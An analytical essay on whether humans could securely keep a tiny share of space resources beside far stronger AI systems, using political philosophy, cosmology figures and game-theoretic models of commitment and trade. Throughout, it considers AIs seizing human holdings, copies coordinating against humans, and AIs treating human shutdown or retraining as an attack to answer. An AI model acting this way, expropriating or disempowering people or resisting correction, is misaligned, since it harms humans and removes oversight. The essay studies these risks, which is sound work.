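# Can humans hold a tiny share of the future's resources securely without the power to defend it?

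## What is the small-share proposal, and what would make the share secure?

The small-share proposal is that humans could live alongside AI systems far more capable than themselves by keeping a tiny fraction of the resources in space and leaving the rest to the AIs. Space holds so many resources that this small share would be negligible to the AIs but enough to keep every human in comfort. The holding is the particular territory, machines or legal claims that make up the share. People with so little would probably lack matching power, meaning enough force or control to stop the strongest other party from taking the holding. Writers on the subject disagree about whether anything else could keep it in human hands.

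*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the clearest statement of the small-share proposal. It considers AI systems that have conscious experiences or some other claim to moral consideration. Some of these could be "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. The paper compares three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

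A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, would rate C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now. The bargain works because a total utilitarian values each additional galaxy about as much as the last, while a human life improves a great deal with the first increments of wealth and hardly at all with the trillionth. The 90% figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and someone who wanted as many human descendants as possible would reject it.

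Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that anything leaving Earth today could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, galaxies now more than about 16.5 billion light years away are already permanently out of reach. One galaxy is one part in 20 billion of the reachable total, or 0.000000005%. Ord also estimates that about three galaxies slip out of reach every year, so an AI civilisation that left one galaxy to humans would give up roughly what it would lose by setting out four months late.

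Twenty billion reachable galaxies is an upper limit, because it assumes travel at the speed of light. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter, which would make one galaxy one part in 20 million. Ord also relies on the standard cosmological model, which he does not regard as settled. Corrections of this size would not undermine the proposal, because present human needs are tiny compared with the output of a single star. By Ord's figures, the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 30 trillion times the roughly 12 trillion watts humanity now controls.

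Even the proposal's supporters use "small" for a wide range of shares. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the three policies and tentatively suggest minimum levels for humans, with a weaker case for each more generous one. Everybody should have access to a fantastically good life, each person should have at least one quadrillionth of accessible resources, and present-day humanity should control a significant fraction, for example 10%. The amounts below assume Ord's 20 billion galaxies and a population of eight billion.

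| Share for humans | Fraction of the total | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 0.000000005% | 1 |
| One quadrillionth for each person | 0.0008% | 160,000 |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 2 million |
| A significant fraction | 10% | 2 billion |

Only the first three rows count as small shares here, because an owner of a tenth of everything might have considerable force of its own.

### The standard case

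In the standard case, AI systems do nearly all the work and hold nearly all the force, while humans live on what they own. This is also the case where security is hardest to explain. People who retire to a foreign country are in a milder version of this position, since they sell no labour there and depend on local law to protect their savings, though they can turn to an embassy.

Shulman and Bostrom note that software is cheap to copy. If firms keep producing digital minds and the hardware to run them until a mind's wage barely covers its cost, wages could fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to survive. Humans would then depend on property or transfer payments. Military power could also shift away from humans. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to resources in space could quickly outgrow a society without them, until the smaller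 one was powerless in any conflict. They say an early attack would take many resources, but coercion after such growth might take few, and so be more attractive.

The standard case describes where things might end up, but not the transition to that outcome. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay that expects humans to survive on a "tiny sliver" of resources, places the remaining dangers and opportunities in the transition, while AIs still lack an overwhelming advantage. Humans would have something to bargain with during that period, but the standard case begins after they have used it up.

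### Size, sufficiency, possession and security

People who discuss the proposal often run together four properties of a holding that can come apart.

A share's size is the fraction of all resources it represents. A share is sufficient if it supports the lives people want to lead on it, which depends on how many people there are and what they want. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future with an excellent quality of life in which no human could ever grow to match the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. In the very distant future, as energy runs down everywhere, a small share would also limit how long anyone could live. So a share may be enough for comfort but not for larger ambitions. Sufficiency also depends on who counts as a claimant. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if fast-copying digital minds received the same basic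 income as humans, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live.

Possessing something means controlling it now. Humans possess the Earth, but nobody possesses the other galaxies. Bostrom and Shulman note that existing territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework for space, where the overwhelming majority of future resources lie. So under policy C, humans would first have to acquire most of their 0.01%.

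A share is secure if its holder has a high probability of keeping it over a stated period, even if the stronger party's wishes change. Someone who keeps a house only because a powerful neighbour is in a generous mood is fortunate but not secure. That person is exposed to the neighbour's power to interfere at will, which political philosophers call domination.

A large, fertile farm on an undefended border has the first three properties but lacks the fourth. The arithmetic of galaxies shows that a small share could be enough, but not whether humans would keep it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this. They see the greater challenge as achieving an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other", and they leave its design largely open.

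### One dominant AI or many

Security may also depend on whether humans face one dominant AI or many. A single dominant AI would hold nearly all the force, and no outside power could punish it for expropriation, which means taking a holding without the holder's consent, by force or by changing the law. The share's security would then depend on that AI's goals and whatever restrains it from within. If several AIs with different goals shared the force, each would have to consider how the others might react. A human holder might find allies or trading partners among them, but might also be harmed in fights between them.

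Neither one dominant AI nor many rival AIs would plainly be safer for humans with a small share. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought on how early choices could fix the long-run future, treats competition between powers as one of the main reasons political arrangements have changed over time. A single global power would remove that source of change, so if one AI were dominant, its treatment of humans, good or bad, could last a very long time. Among many AIs, humans might find a protector even if a single dominant AI would not protect them, but rivalry would keep changing who held power, and any of these changes might go badly for the weakest owner.

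The number of separate machines is a poor guide to whether there is one dominant AI or many. Bostrom and Shulman note that an AI with non-indexical goals, which make no reference to the particular agent who has them, can be copied to produce many agents with the same goals. A million such copies working together amount to one dominant AI. Two systems are enough to count as many if they have opposed goals and comparable force.

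### Security over time

A claim that a holding is secure means little without a period attached. Let h be the annual risk of loss, the probability that humans lose the holding in a given year. They keep it through one year with probability 1 − h, through two years with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and through T years with probability

S = (1 − h)^T

Suppose the annual risk of losing the share is 0.1%. The share would be nearly safe over a human lifetime, but the chance S that humans still hold it after 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

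The formula also gives the largest annual risk h that allows a target probability S of lasting T years: h = 1 − S^(1/T). A 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires an annual risk of at most about one in ten thousand, and a 90% chance of lasting a million years requires at most about one in ten million. If h stays fixed at any value above zero, S falls towards zero as T grows.

A constant, independent risk is a simplification, and the errors it introduces run in more than one direction.

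The annual risk of losing the share might fall over time. Forethought's essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government very likely to hold power for 10 years uses that time to make the next 20 years safe, then the next 40, and so on. A guarantee of human property could become more secure in the same way. For example, if the chance of loss were 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, and kept halving, the chance of never losing the share would be about 81%. With a constant risk, that chance would fall toward zero over time.

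The risk of losing the share might instead be far higher than human history suggests. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep coming at their historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a person would have to live through an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifespan. They think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. If politics sped up a thousandfold, a risk of 0.1% for each year of the AIs' experience would become a 63% risk for each calendar year, and the chance of keeping a holding for ten calendar years would be about one in 22,000. That assumption is extreme, because wars depend on ships and factories, which do not speed up with thought. But even a small part of the effect would make historical rates a poor guide.

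An arrangement's survival in one year is also correlated with its survival in others. Suppose an arrangement is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 0.2% annual risk of failure. The average annual risk is 0.1%, yet the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 57%, compared with 37% if the risk were known to be 0.1%, because there is a 50% chance that the arrangement carries no risk. Each peaceful century would be some evidence that the arrangement was safe.

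Finally, the formula treats a loss as permanent. That is the sensible assumption for a holder without matching power, because the states that have recovered lost territory have usually relied on armies or powerful allies.

### What might protect the holding

Protecting a small share therefore requires keeping the annual risk of losing it very low for a very long time. Writers have proposed several ways to do this.

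- The AIs might be indifferent to so small a holding and never bother to take it, a hope that critics test with the sliver of sunlight that falls on the Earth.
- The AIs might care about humans a little, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats even a slight concern for human welfare as enough when the cost of acting on it is trivial.
- Trade might give them a reason for peace, since, according to the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cooperative trade generates immense value in the long run while violence destroys it.
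- The AIs might protect human property for the sake of their own, as Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, and again in an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), argues, because a coalition that robbed humans would leave each AI wondering whether it was next.
- Deterrence might make seizure cost more than the holding is worth, especially under a defence advantage, a state of technology in which holding territory costs much less than seizing it.
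- Humans and AIs might bind themselves in advance, for instance through what Bostrom and Shulman call "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently.
- An AI-enforced institution, meaning a constitution or treaty carried out by AI systems built to have its enforcement as their goal, might go on protecting the holding through centuries and changes of AI system, with stored copies of the original enforcer, on Forethought's design, to check that its successors still had the same goals.

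## Why might generous terms last only at the AI's pleasure?

Each of these protections answers the same objection: people who cannot defend a holding keep it only for as long as the stronger party allows. In steps:

1. A right to a holding protects its holder only if someone enforces it.
2. Enforcing a right against the strongest party takes matching power.
3. In the standard case, humans with a small share have no such power, and nobody except the AIs has it.
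4. So humans keep the holding only while the AIs choose to let them, whatever a treaty or title deed promises.

If generous terms last only as long as the AIs want them to, humans' share is not secure. Humans might still keep it, since the AIs might never change their minds. It might also be false that only power can enforce a right. For example, the prospect of losing trade might restrain an AI that had stopped caring about humans.

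### The objection in Hobbes, Hume and Pettit

The claim that rights need enforcement is most familiar from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 17, Hobbes argues that justice and mercy run against natural passions such as pride and revenge, so people observe them only when they fear some power that makes them do so. He says that covenants, or binding promises, are only words unless force backs them, and that where no power is strong enough to protect people, each may lawfully rely on his own strength and skill.

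Hobbes's remedy was a common power that everyone would fear. He thought people had reason to want one because they are roughly equal. Even the weakest person, he says in chapter 13, can kill the strongest by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. In the standard case humans could not threaten the AIs even by acting together, so the AIs would not need a common power to protect them from humans. Only the strongest AI could enforce the promise, and it would also be the one that might break it.

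The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that people follow rules of property because the rules are useful in ordinary conditions, where goods are neither unlimited nor desperately scarce. He thought the rules lapse when conditions change enough. After a shipwreck, he suggested, it is no crime to grab whatever might save one's life, regardless of who owned it.

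Hume then imagined creatures living among humans, rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He argued that humans ought to treat them gently but would owe them no justice. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote, and only kindness would limit what humans did to them. He reasoned that rules of property restrain people because breaking them causes trouble, and robbing these creatures would never cause humans any. In the small-share proposal, humans would be in the creatures' position.

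Hume predicts that creatures so weak would hold things only by permission, and he also makes the moral claim that they would have no right to anything. The objection to the small share depends only on the prediction, which someone can accept while believing that the weak have full property rights.

The prediction also depends on how complete the weakness is, and Hume's own examples involve less extreme weakness. He wrote that men in every country had enough combined force to keep women in a kind of slavery, yet women commonly broke up the alliance of men and came to share the rights of society. This suggests that the weak can gain a good deal when the strong are not united. He also wrote that Europeans, imagining themselves as far above "Indians" as people are above animals, had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity, the kindness he counted as the last check.

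This dependence is easy to overlook in economic forecasts where AIs do the work and humans live on returns from capital, because economists usually take enforced property rights as given. A title to land or shares is often an entry in a record that a state or company keeps. The entry is worth something because the state can detect violations, has the force to punish them, and is willing to act for an owner against someone else. An economist who assumes that humans would keep receiving dividends therefore also assumes that someone powerful would keep enforcing their claims. If only AIs had that power, the forecast would rest on the disputed assumption that they would keep using it on humans' behalf.

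The republican theory of freedom identifies freedom with the absence of domination. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free to make a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it. Their standard illustration is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may be better off than one with a cruel master, but he acts by permission, which lasts only while the master remains well disposed.

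Pettit holds that a check on a master generally has to come from outside the master's own will. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes him as requiring independence even from "the goodwill of others". A master who believes interference is wrong still dominates the slave, because he might act against his belief out of weakness or malice. By this standard, an AI sincerely committed on moral grounds to respecting human property would still dominate humans. Pettit does accept an internal check that makes someone unable to interfere, as a phobia does. An AI might therefore pass his test if it were unable to take human property, but it would not pass by merely deciding against taking it.

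### Safe holdings without power of one's own

Depending on a stronger party does not by itself make a holding insecure. A modern government could seize any one citizen's house, yet many people own houses with little fear of that. Retirees, and Alaskans who receive a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund, live partly on claims they could never enforce themselves.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks owners must be able to defend their own property. It is weaker against the premise that someone with power must stand behind the owner, because today's homeowner has people behind her. Lovett and Pettit describe how citizens provide this backing in a democracy. They ordinarily control the government by voting, campaigning and going to court, and if it disregarded those channels, they could still check it through their readiness to resist. No one could do that alone, but protesters can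 expect support where everyone knows that others will also protest against abuses and where civic groups are ready to organise them. Lovett and Pettit expect this check to fail where governments intimidate their citizens or where citizens do not care about politics.

A government also acts through soldiers, judges and clerks, many of whom own homes themselves. To seize property on a large scale, it would need their cooperation. In the standard case AIs would fill those posts too, so there would be no human officials to refuse orders. The safety of today's homeowners shows that an individual can keep her property without power of her own, but it is weak evidence about a future in which no human has any power. If several AIs had comparable force, some of them might protect human owners as fellow citizens do now.

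### Threats that are possible but very unlikely

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer criticise Pettit from the liberal view that freedom is the absence of interference. They argue that possible but very improbable interference hardly reduces a person's freedom. In *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain that the more probable it is that someone would stop a person who tried to do something, the less free that person is.

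On this view, the slave of a kind master is usually still less free than other people. Masters' moods change, and a harsh master may replace a kind one. A slave who stays safe by flattery also can't speak his mind and then go about his business undisturbed. Carter and Shnayderman count the loss of such combinations of actions as a loss of freedom.

That leaves only the case where interference really is extremely unlikely. Liberals reply that such a case is unrealistic, and that if it did arise, the person would have no reason for constant fear. Simpson describes Kramer's example of a gentle giant who has overwhelming power but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. In Kramer's view, the giant dominates people without making them less free. An AI that held nearly all the world's force and took no interest in the Earth would resemble this giant.

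Carter and Shnayderman also warn that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would be free. A man whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep would be as unfree as a slave with a kind master. They direct this example at a related theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini. They acknowledge that Pettit can escape it, because he counts a power as dominating only if its owner could use it with impunity, and the wife would face punishment. But they argue that some group might always seize the state and gain impunity, which would make everyone unfree on Pettit's theory too. A single dominant AI would already have impunity, so its position would resemble the master's even on Pettit's narrower test.

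Pettit rejects the appeal to probability. Goldwater reports that Carter and Kramer concede that their view makes interference with the slave a matter of likelihood, and that Pettit does not think this adequately explains why the slave is unfree. Simpson quotes Pettit as denying that people can make themselves free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Lovett and Pettit deny that they neglect probability. They want a person's protection to be as likely as possible to work in every situation, including those in which the powerful party wants to interfere, however improbable those are.

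Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers whether the two theories might reach equivalent judgements about freedom, perhaps because power and probable interference usually occur together. A simple calculation shows how they could come apart in the case of AI. Let p be the chance in a given year that a dominant AI comes to want the holding, and let q be the chance that it takes the holding if it wants it. The annual risk of loss is then

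h = p × q

Suppose one AI has only a 0.0001 chance of turning greedy in a given year (p), but nothing could stop it if it did, so its chance of succeeding (q) is 1. Suppose another AI is far more likely to turn greedy, with p at 0.01, but strong outside checks hold q to 0.01. Both pose an annual risk of one in 10,000, so someone who cared only about that risk would be indifferent between them. On Pettit's view, the unchecked AI dominates humans completely, while the AI with outside checks comes much closer to leaving them free.

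Someone who cares only about the odds still has a reason to prefer outside checks, because an estimate of p is a guess about what a mind more capable than any human will want for the next thousand years. If q were 1, a small error in that estimate would matter a great deal. Kramer, quoted by Carter and Shnayderman, writes of human politics that the best way to make oppression unlikely is typically to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. In the standard case, the AIs already have that power.

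### Whether anyone escapes domination

Thomas Simpson argues that if Pettit is right about what freedom requires, nobody can be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two can together. If one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave clearly depends on both kind masters not changing their minds. Simpson thinks the slave still lacks freedom even if all three are kind, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission and would still be wise to flatter them.

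Pettit gives a parallel case from rural India, in which a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchable, takes water from a well that upper castes also use. If every villager has sincerely given up caste prejudice, the man can pump water without fear. Yet only the villagers' moral convictions have changed, and Pettit does not accept convictions as a check.

Simpson applies his conclusion to everyone who lives in society, not only to minorities among hostile majorities. He holds that any group able to coordinate against a person dominates that person, and that even kings and generals are exposed to some such group. He thinks better institutions would not solve the problem. Pettit relies on the people to keep the state in check, but Simpson argues that a people strong enough to resist a state is strong enough to overpower any one of its members. He concludes that freedom must be compatible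 with exposure to other people's power, and that everyone's freedom relies on the virtue of others. If he is right, depending on AIs would not be a new kind of misfortune, though humans would be relying on the character of AIs, not of their human neighbours.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people do not have a joint power just because they would have it if they coordinated. They describe a woman who jogs through a park each evening, past many neighbours, any two of whom could attack her if they coordinated. Even if two of them wished to, each would have to know of the other's wish, and both would have to know of a plan for acting on it. Neighbours seldom know such things about one another, and asking is risky. By contrast, white customers in a café in the segregated American South dominate a Black customer even if nobody moves, because they all know that the others would help throw the customer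 out. Lovett and Pettit add that citizens ready to resist a bad government are not thereby ready to turn on a random individual, because the norms that unite them against the government would lead them to oppose such an attack.

This defence depends on obstacles to coordination, and AIs might face few of them. Copies of one system with the same goals could know what the others wanted and settle on a plan almost at once. They would be much more like the customers in the segregated café than like the jogger's neighbours. AIs with different goals would have more reason to distrust one another, though they might still find it easier than people do to tell what the others intended. So Lovett and Pettit's reply to Simpson may well work for human societies but offer little reassurance to humans who live among AIs. The matter is unsettled even for human societies. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its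 unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

Simpson argues that social norms cannot protect people independently of anyone's will, because disapproval alone does not stop theft or murder and somebody has to impose the penalties. However, he adds, "Perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection." That would include a device that guarded a holding automatically and could not decide otherwise, but not an AI that considered each year whether humans deserved its protection.

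### Losing the share and living by another's leave

People who object that humans would live at the AIs' pleasure may mean that humans would probably lose their share, or that depending on the AIs' permission is bad even if humans never lose it.

The complaint about loss is a prediction, so evidence can count for or against it. The risk depends on what the AIs want, how stable their wishes are, and what they would lose by taking the holding. A supporter of the small share can answer by showing that the annual risk of loss is low enough, whatever keeps it low. Reliable kindness would be enough, and so would self-interest, unless the AIs faced a commitment problem, in which the stronger side cannot make a promise it will later have reason to keep.

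The complaint about dependence is a moral judgement, and a low risk of loss does not answer it. Suppose a kind AI will never touch the human galaxy, and everyone knows this. On Pettit's view, the AI still dominates humans if only its kindness holds it back. Lovett and Pettit's rough test of whether people have enough protection is whether they can look others in the eye without fear or deference due to the others' power to interfere. Humans in this galaxy might have nothing to fear and still have reason to defer. Simpson, drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, suspects that the real wrong in the kind master's case is the slave's inferior status, and that it has little to do with freedom. Humans with a small share could also object to their inferior status, so the problem remains on his diagnosis.

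Some people might gladly accept an inferior position in return for a comfortable life that was almost certain to last, while others might think no amount of comfort made up for it. Reducing humans' dependence on the AIs can also conflict with reducing their risk of loss. Making the AIs kinder would lower the risk but leave humans just as dependent. Giving humans some means of resistance would make them less dependent, but it might raise the risk if the AIs came to see them as a threat.

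## Why can't the stronger side simply promise?

The simplest answer to the objection would be for the AIs to promise humans one galaxy for good, in return for humans handing over nearly everything else without a fight. Both sides might sincerely want this deal. But humans would give up their power at once, while the AIs would have to keep their promise long after anyone could force them to. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing will stop it.

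### Wars that neither side wants

Political scientists worked out much of the logic of commitment problems to explain war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates the puzzle with two countries, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80% chance of winning. If each side's losses from fighting were worth a tenth of what they were disputing, Strongland would expect to net 70% from a war and Weakville 10%. Any split that gave Strongland between 70% and 90% would be at least as good as war for both.

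Fearon showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements both sides would prefer to war, and he found essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach one. The first is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they can gain by bluffing. The second is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement.

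Fearon (1995) described three situations in which states cannot rely on each other's promises. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to hold back later, so a declining rival may attack while it still can. Where striking first gives a big advantage, neither side can trust the other to wait. And a state may refuse to give up land, such as high ground, that would strengthen its rival in the next dispute. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced all three to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Powell also argued that disputes over things nobody can divide are really commitment problems. Two states that both wanted a whole city could toss a coin for it instead of fighting, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

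Humans and AIs might face several of these difficulties at once. If humans handed over factories, power stations and armies, they would cause the shift in power themselves, and each concession would weaken them in the next negotiation. Both sides might also want the whole Earth, and a coin toss would not settle who gets it if the loser were strong enough to ignore the result.

### A worked example

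Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide in each of two periods. A war now would settle who gets the resources in both periods. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.6, but by the second period the AI will be so much stronger that their chance will be only 0.05. Each side would lose 0.1 units of resources by fighting a war.

If they fight now, humans expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 and the AI expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The war wastes 0.2 in total, so both could do better by dividing the two units peacefully.

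| Outcome | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Peaceful split that both prefer to war | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Peace if the AI pays nothing later | 1 | 1 |

The peaceful split fails because the AI can't hand over the humans' full share at once. The first period has only one unit to give, so the remaining 0.15 must come in the second. By then humans could not credibly threaten to fight, since in a war over the second unit they would win 0.05 on average and lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI would have no reason to hand over the 0.15. Humans who foresee this expect at most 1 from peace and 1.1 from war, so they fight.

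The AI is also worse off because it can't bind itself, ending up with 0.7 when it could have had 0.85. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states. The rising power would like to offer a guarantee and the declining one would like to accept it, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising power was dominant.

The outcome depends on how far and how fast power shifts. If humans still had a 0.2 chance of winning in the second period, they could insist on 0.1 of the second unit, which would make peace worth as much to them as war. If their chance of winning now were 0.55 or lower, giving them the whole first unit would be enough to keep them from fighting.

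The example also treats every bit of resources as equally valuable, which supporters of the small share deny. Suppose instead that humans care only about having enough in each period, that a sliver is enough, and that having enough for one period is worth 1 to them. War is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to them, as before. Peace guarantees them 1 in the first period, so they should choose it if there is more than a 10% chance that the AI will keep its word in the second.

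That is a much easier test, but it gets harder as the future gets longer. If the war settled a hundred periods instead of two, peace would be the better choice for humans only if the AI kept its word in almost 60% of the later periods on average. Over a long future, a promise has to be about as reliable as the gamble on war.

### Bargains with nobody above the parties

Ordinary contracts avoid this problem because a court can force either party to keep the agreement. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an outcome that wastes nothing, whoever owns what at the start. In a 2003 paper, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Daron Acemoglu asked why politics doesn't work this way. Countries put up with wasteful rulers and policies even when a better arrangement would produce enough to compensate everyone who lost from the change. He argues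 that a bargain about power has no outside enforcer, so whoever holds the power would have to enforce the bargain against themselves.

A ruler whose hold on the economy keeps everyone poor can promise to stop seizing what people earn, but he can break that promise as long as he rules. He can instead step down in return for a generous pension, but then the citizens can stop paying it. Under the small-share proposal, humans would be in the position of the ruler who steps down. They would give way to AIs that could make the world far richer, and live on an allowance that the AIs could stop at any time.

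### The restraint condition

A promise is only one of the things that might hold a stronger party back. Taking a holding does not pay when

v ≤ c + b + r + k

where

- v is what the AI would gain by taking the holding;
- c is the cost of the force it would need;
- b is the value of the dealings with humans that it would lose;
- r is the standing it would lose with other powers, which is the term Assadi's argument about property relies on, and which does not depend on human labour;
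- k is how much the AI cares about the holder.

This restraint condition sorts the reasons an AI might have for leaving humans alone, but it can't be used to predict what an AI will do until its five terms have values. Each term measures what matters to the AI, so k is large only if the AI minds hurting humans, no matter how badly they would be hurt. The condition also has to hold year after year, as the AI's wishes and opportunities change.

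In the worked example, the AI gains 0.15 by refusing to pay in the second period. Every term on the right is zero, because humans would not fight, there is no later period in which to do business, no other power is watching, and the AI doesn't care. Any combination of reasons to pay worth 0.15 or more would have kept the peace.

A promise has no term of its own, so it helps only if breaking it makes one of the other terms larger. For example, the AI would lose more standing by breaking a promise if other AIs shunned promise-breakers, and it would lose more by using force if they enforced a treaty against it. Later sections discuss each term, starting with future dealings, b, because economists and lawyers have based their most hopeful arguments on them.

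### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, treats humans and AIs as two players who each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs below list the humans' result first.

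| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the AIs face the same choice. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the numbers matters. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

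A pact not to attack would not solve the players' problem. Salib and Goldstein point out that if one side broke the pact and won, there would be no working court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to sue.

They also argue against relying on purely protective rights for AIs, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans lose whatever these rights give to AIs, so the AIs would doubt that humans would keep honouring them. The rights also work only for some payoffs. AIs would prefer obeying to attacking only if they received more than 1,000, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Humans can meet both conditions if their unopposed attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

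The argument applies equally well with the roles reversed. If AIs guaranteed humans a galaxy, they would be granting a protective right that required them to give up a galaxy, so humans should doubt that the AIs would honour it.

As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the private-law rights that companies already have. Contract rights would let an AI make enforceable deals, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing power. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and tort rights would let it sue anyone who harmed it. Each deal would be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. Both sides would gain from each deal, so neither would have to make a sacrifice to keep the arrangement going.

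In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

That sum treats a gain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. More exchanges can make up for discounting the future only if the discounting is very mild, although Salib and Goldstein remark that they would do so in general. If each exchange counted for 1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only about 300. To reach 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% per exchange. An AI that traded daily could meet that requirement while discounting the future by almost 20% a year, but one that traded once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06% a year.

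Peace isn't guaranteed even when trade is worth more than fighting. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, so peace depends on each side believing that the other means to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help with this too, because granting AIs these rights would signal that humans planned to trade.

The argument rests partly on evidence from human societies. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other see less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These studies involve people with similar abilities, so they are weak evidence about partners as unequal as humans and advanced AIs.

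Salib and Goldstein limit their main claim to AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities fall within a wide range around human level. They concede that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humans with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from them. The standard case is close to this. They reply that even a superintelligence might remain only moderately powerful in their sense, as long as human work was still useful to it.

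### Predators that live off human output

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, starts with an AI that gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips, for instance, and needs zinc that humans own. If a government can punish theft harshly enough, and is willing to accept its own losses from doing so, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then asks what the AI would do if it were too strong for any government to punish.

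Suppose several such AIs each dominate their own region, and humans can move part of their production from one region to another. The local AI can steal everything, or it can skim, taking less so that people stay. Let S be its gain from stealing everything once, T what it gets each period by skimming, and s what it gets each period after the victims have moved production elsewhere. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI gives to the next period compared with this one. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

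δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is what the AI would lose later by stealing, discounted for the delay, and the right side is the extra it would take today. If S were 10, T were 4 and s were 1, the AI would skim as long as it valued the next period at least two-thirds as much as this one.

The same inequality applies if a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave, but for a different reason. People who have lost everything have less incentive to produce, so the AI's future takings fall. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Thompson says that this AI has an "encompassing interest" in human output. It taxes people as a calculating autocrat would, leaving them enough that they want to keep working. It might even limit its own powers with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, if humans would produce enough extra in return.

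In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, so the AI would gain little by robbing them. If the AI wants them to produce more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will pay if β ≥ I/E, where β is the weight it gives to goods that arrive later, E is its gain from trade and I is its gain from ignoring humans altogether. Humans deliver as agreed, because otherwise the AI would seize what little they had.

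He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software has no natural lifespan. But even a patient AI would have reason to grab what it could if it feared losing its region to a rival. Competition between AIs might therefore give humans somewhere to go but also make their rulers less patient.

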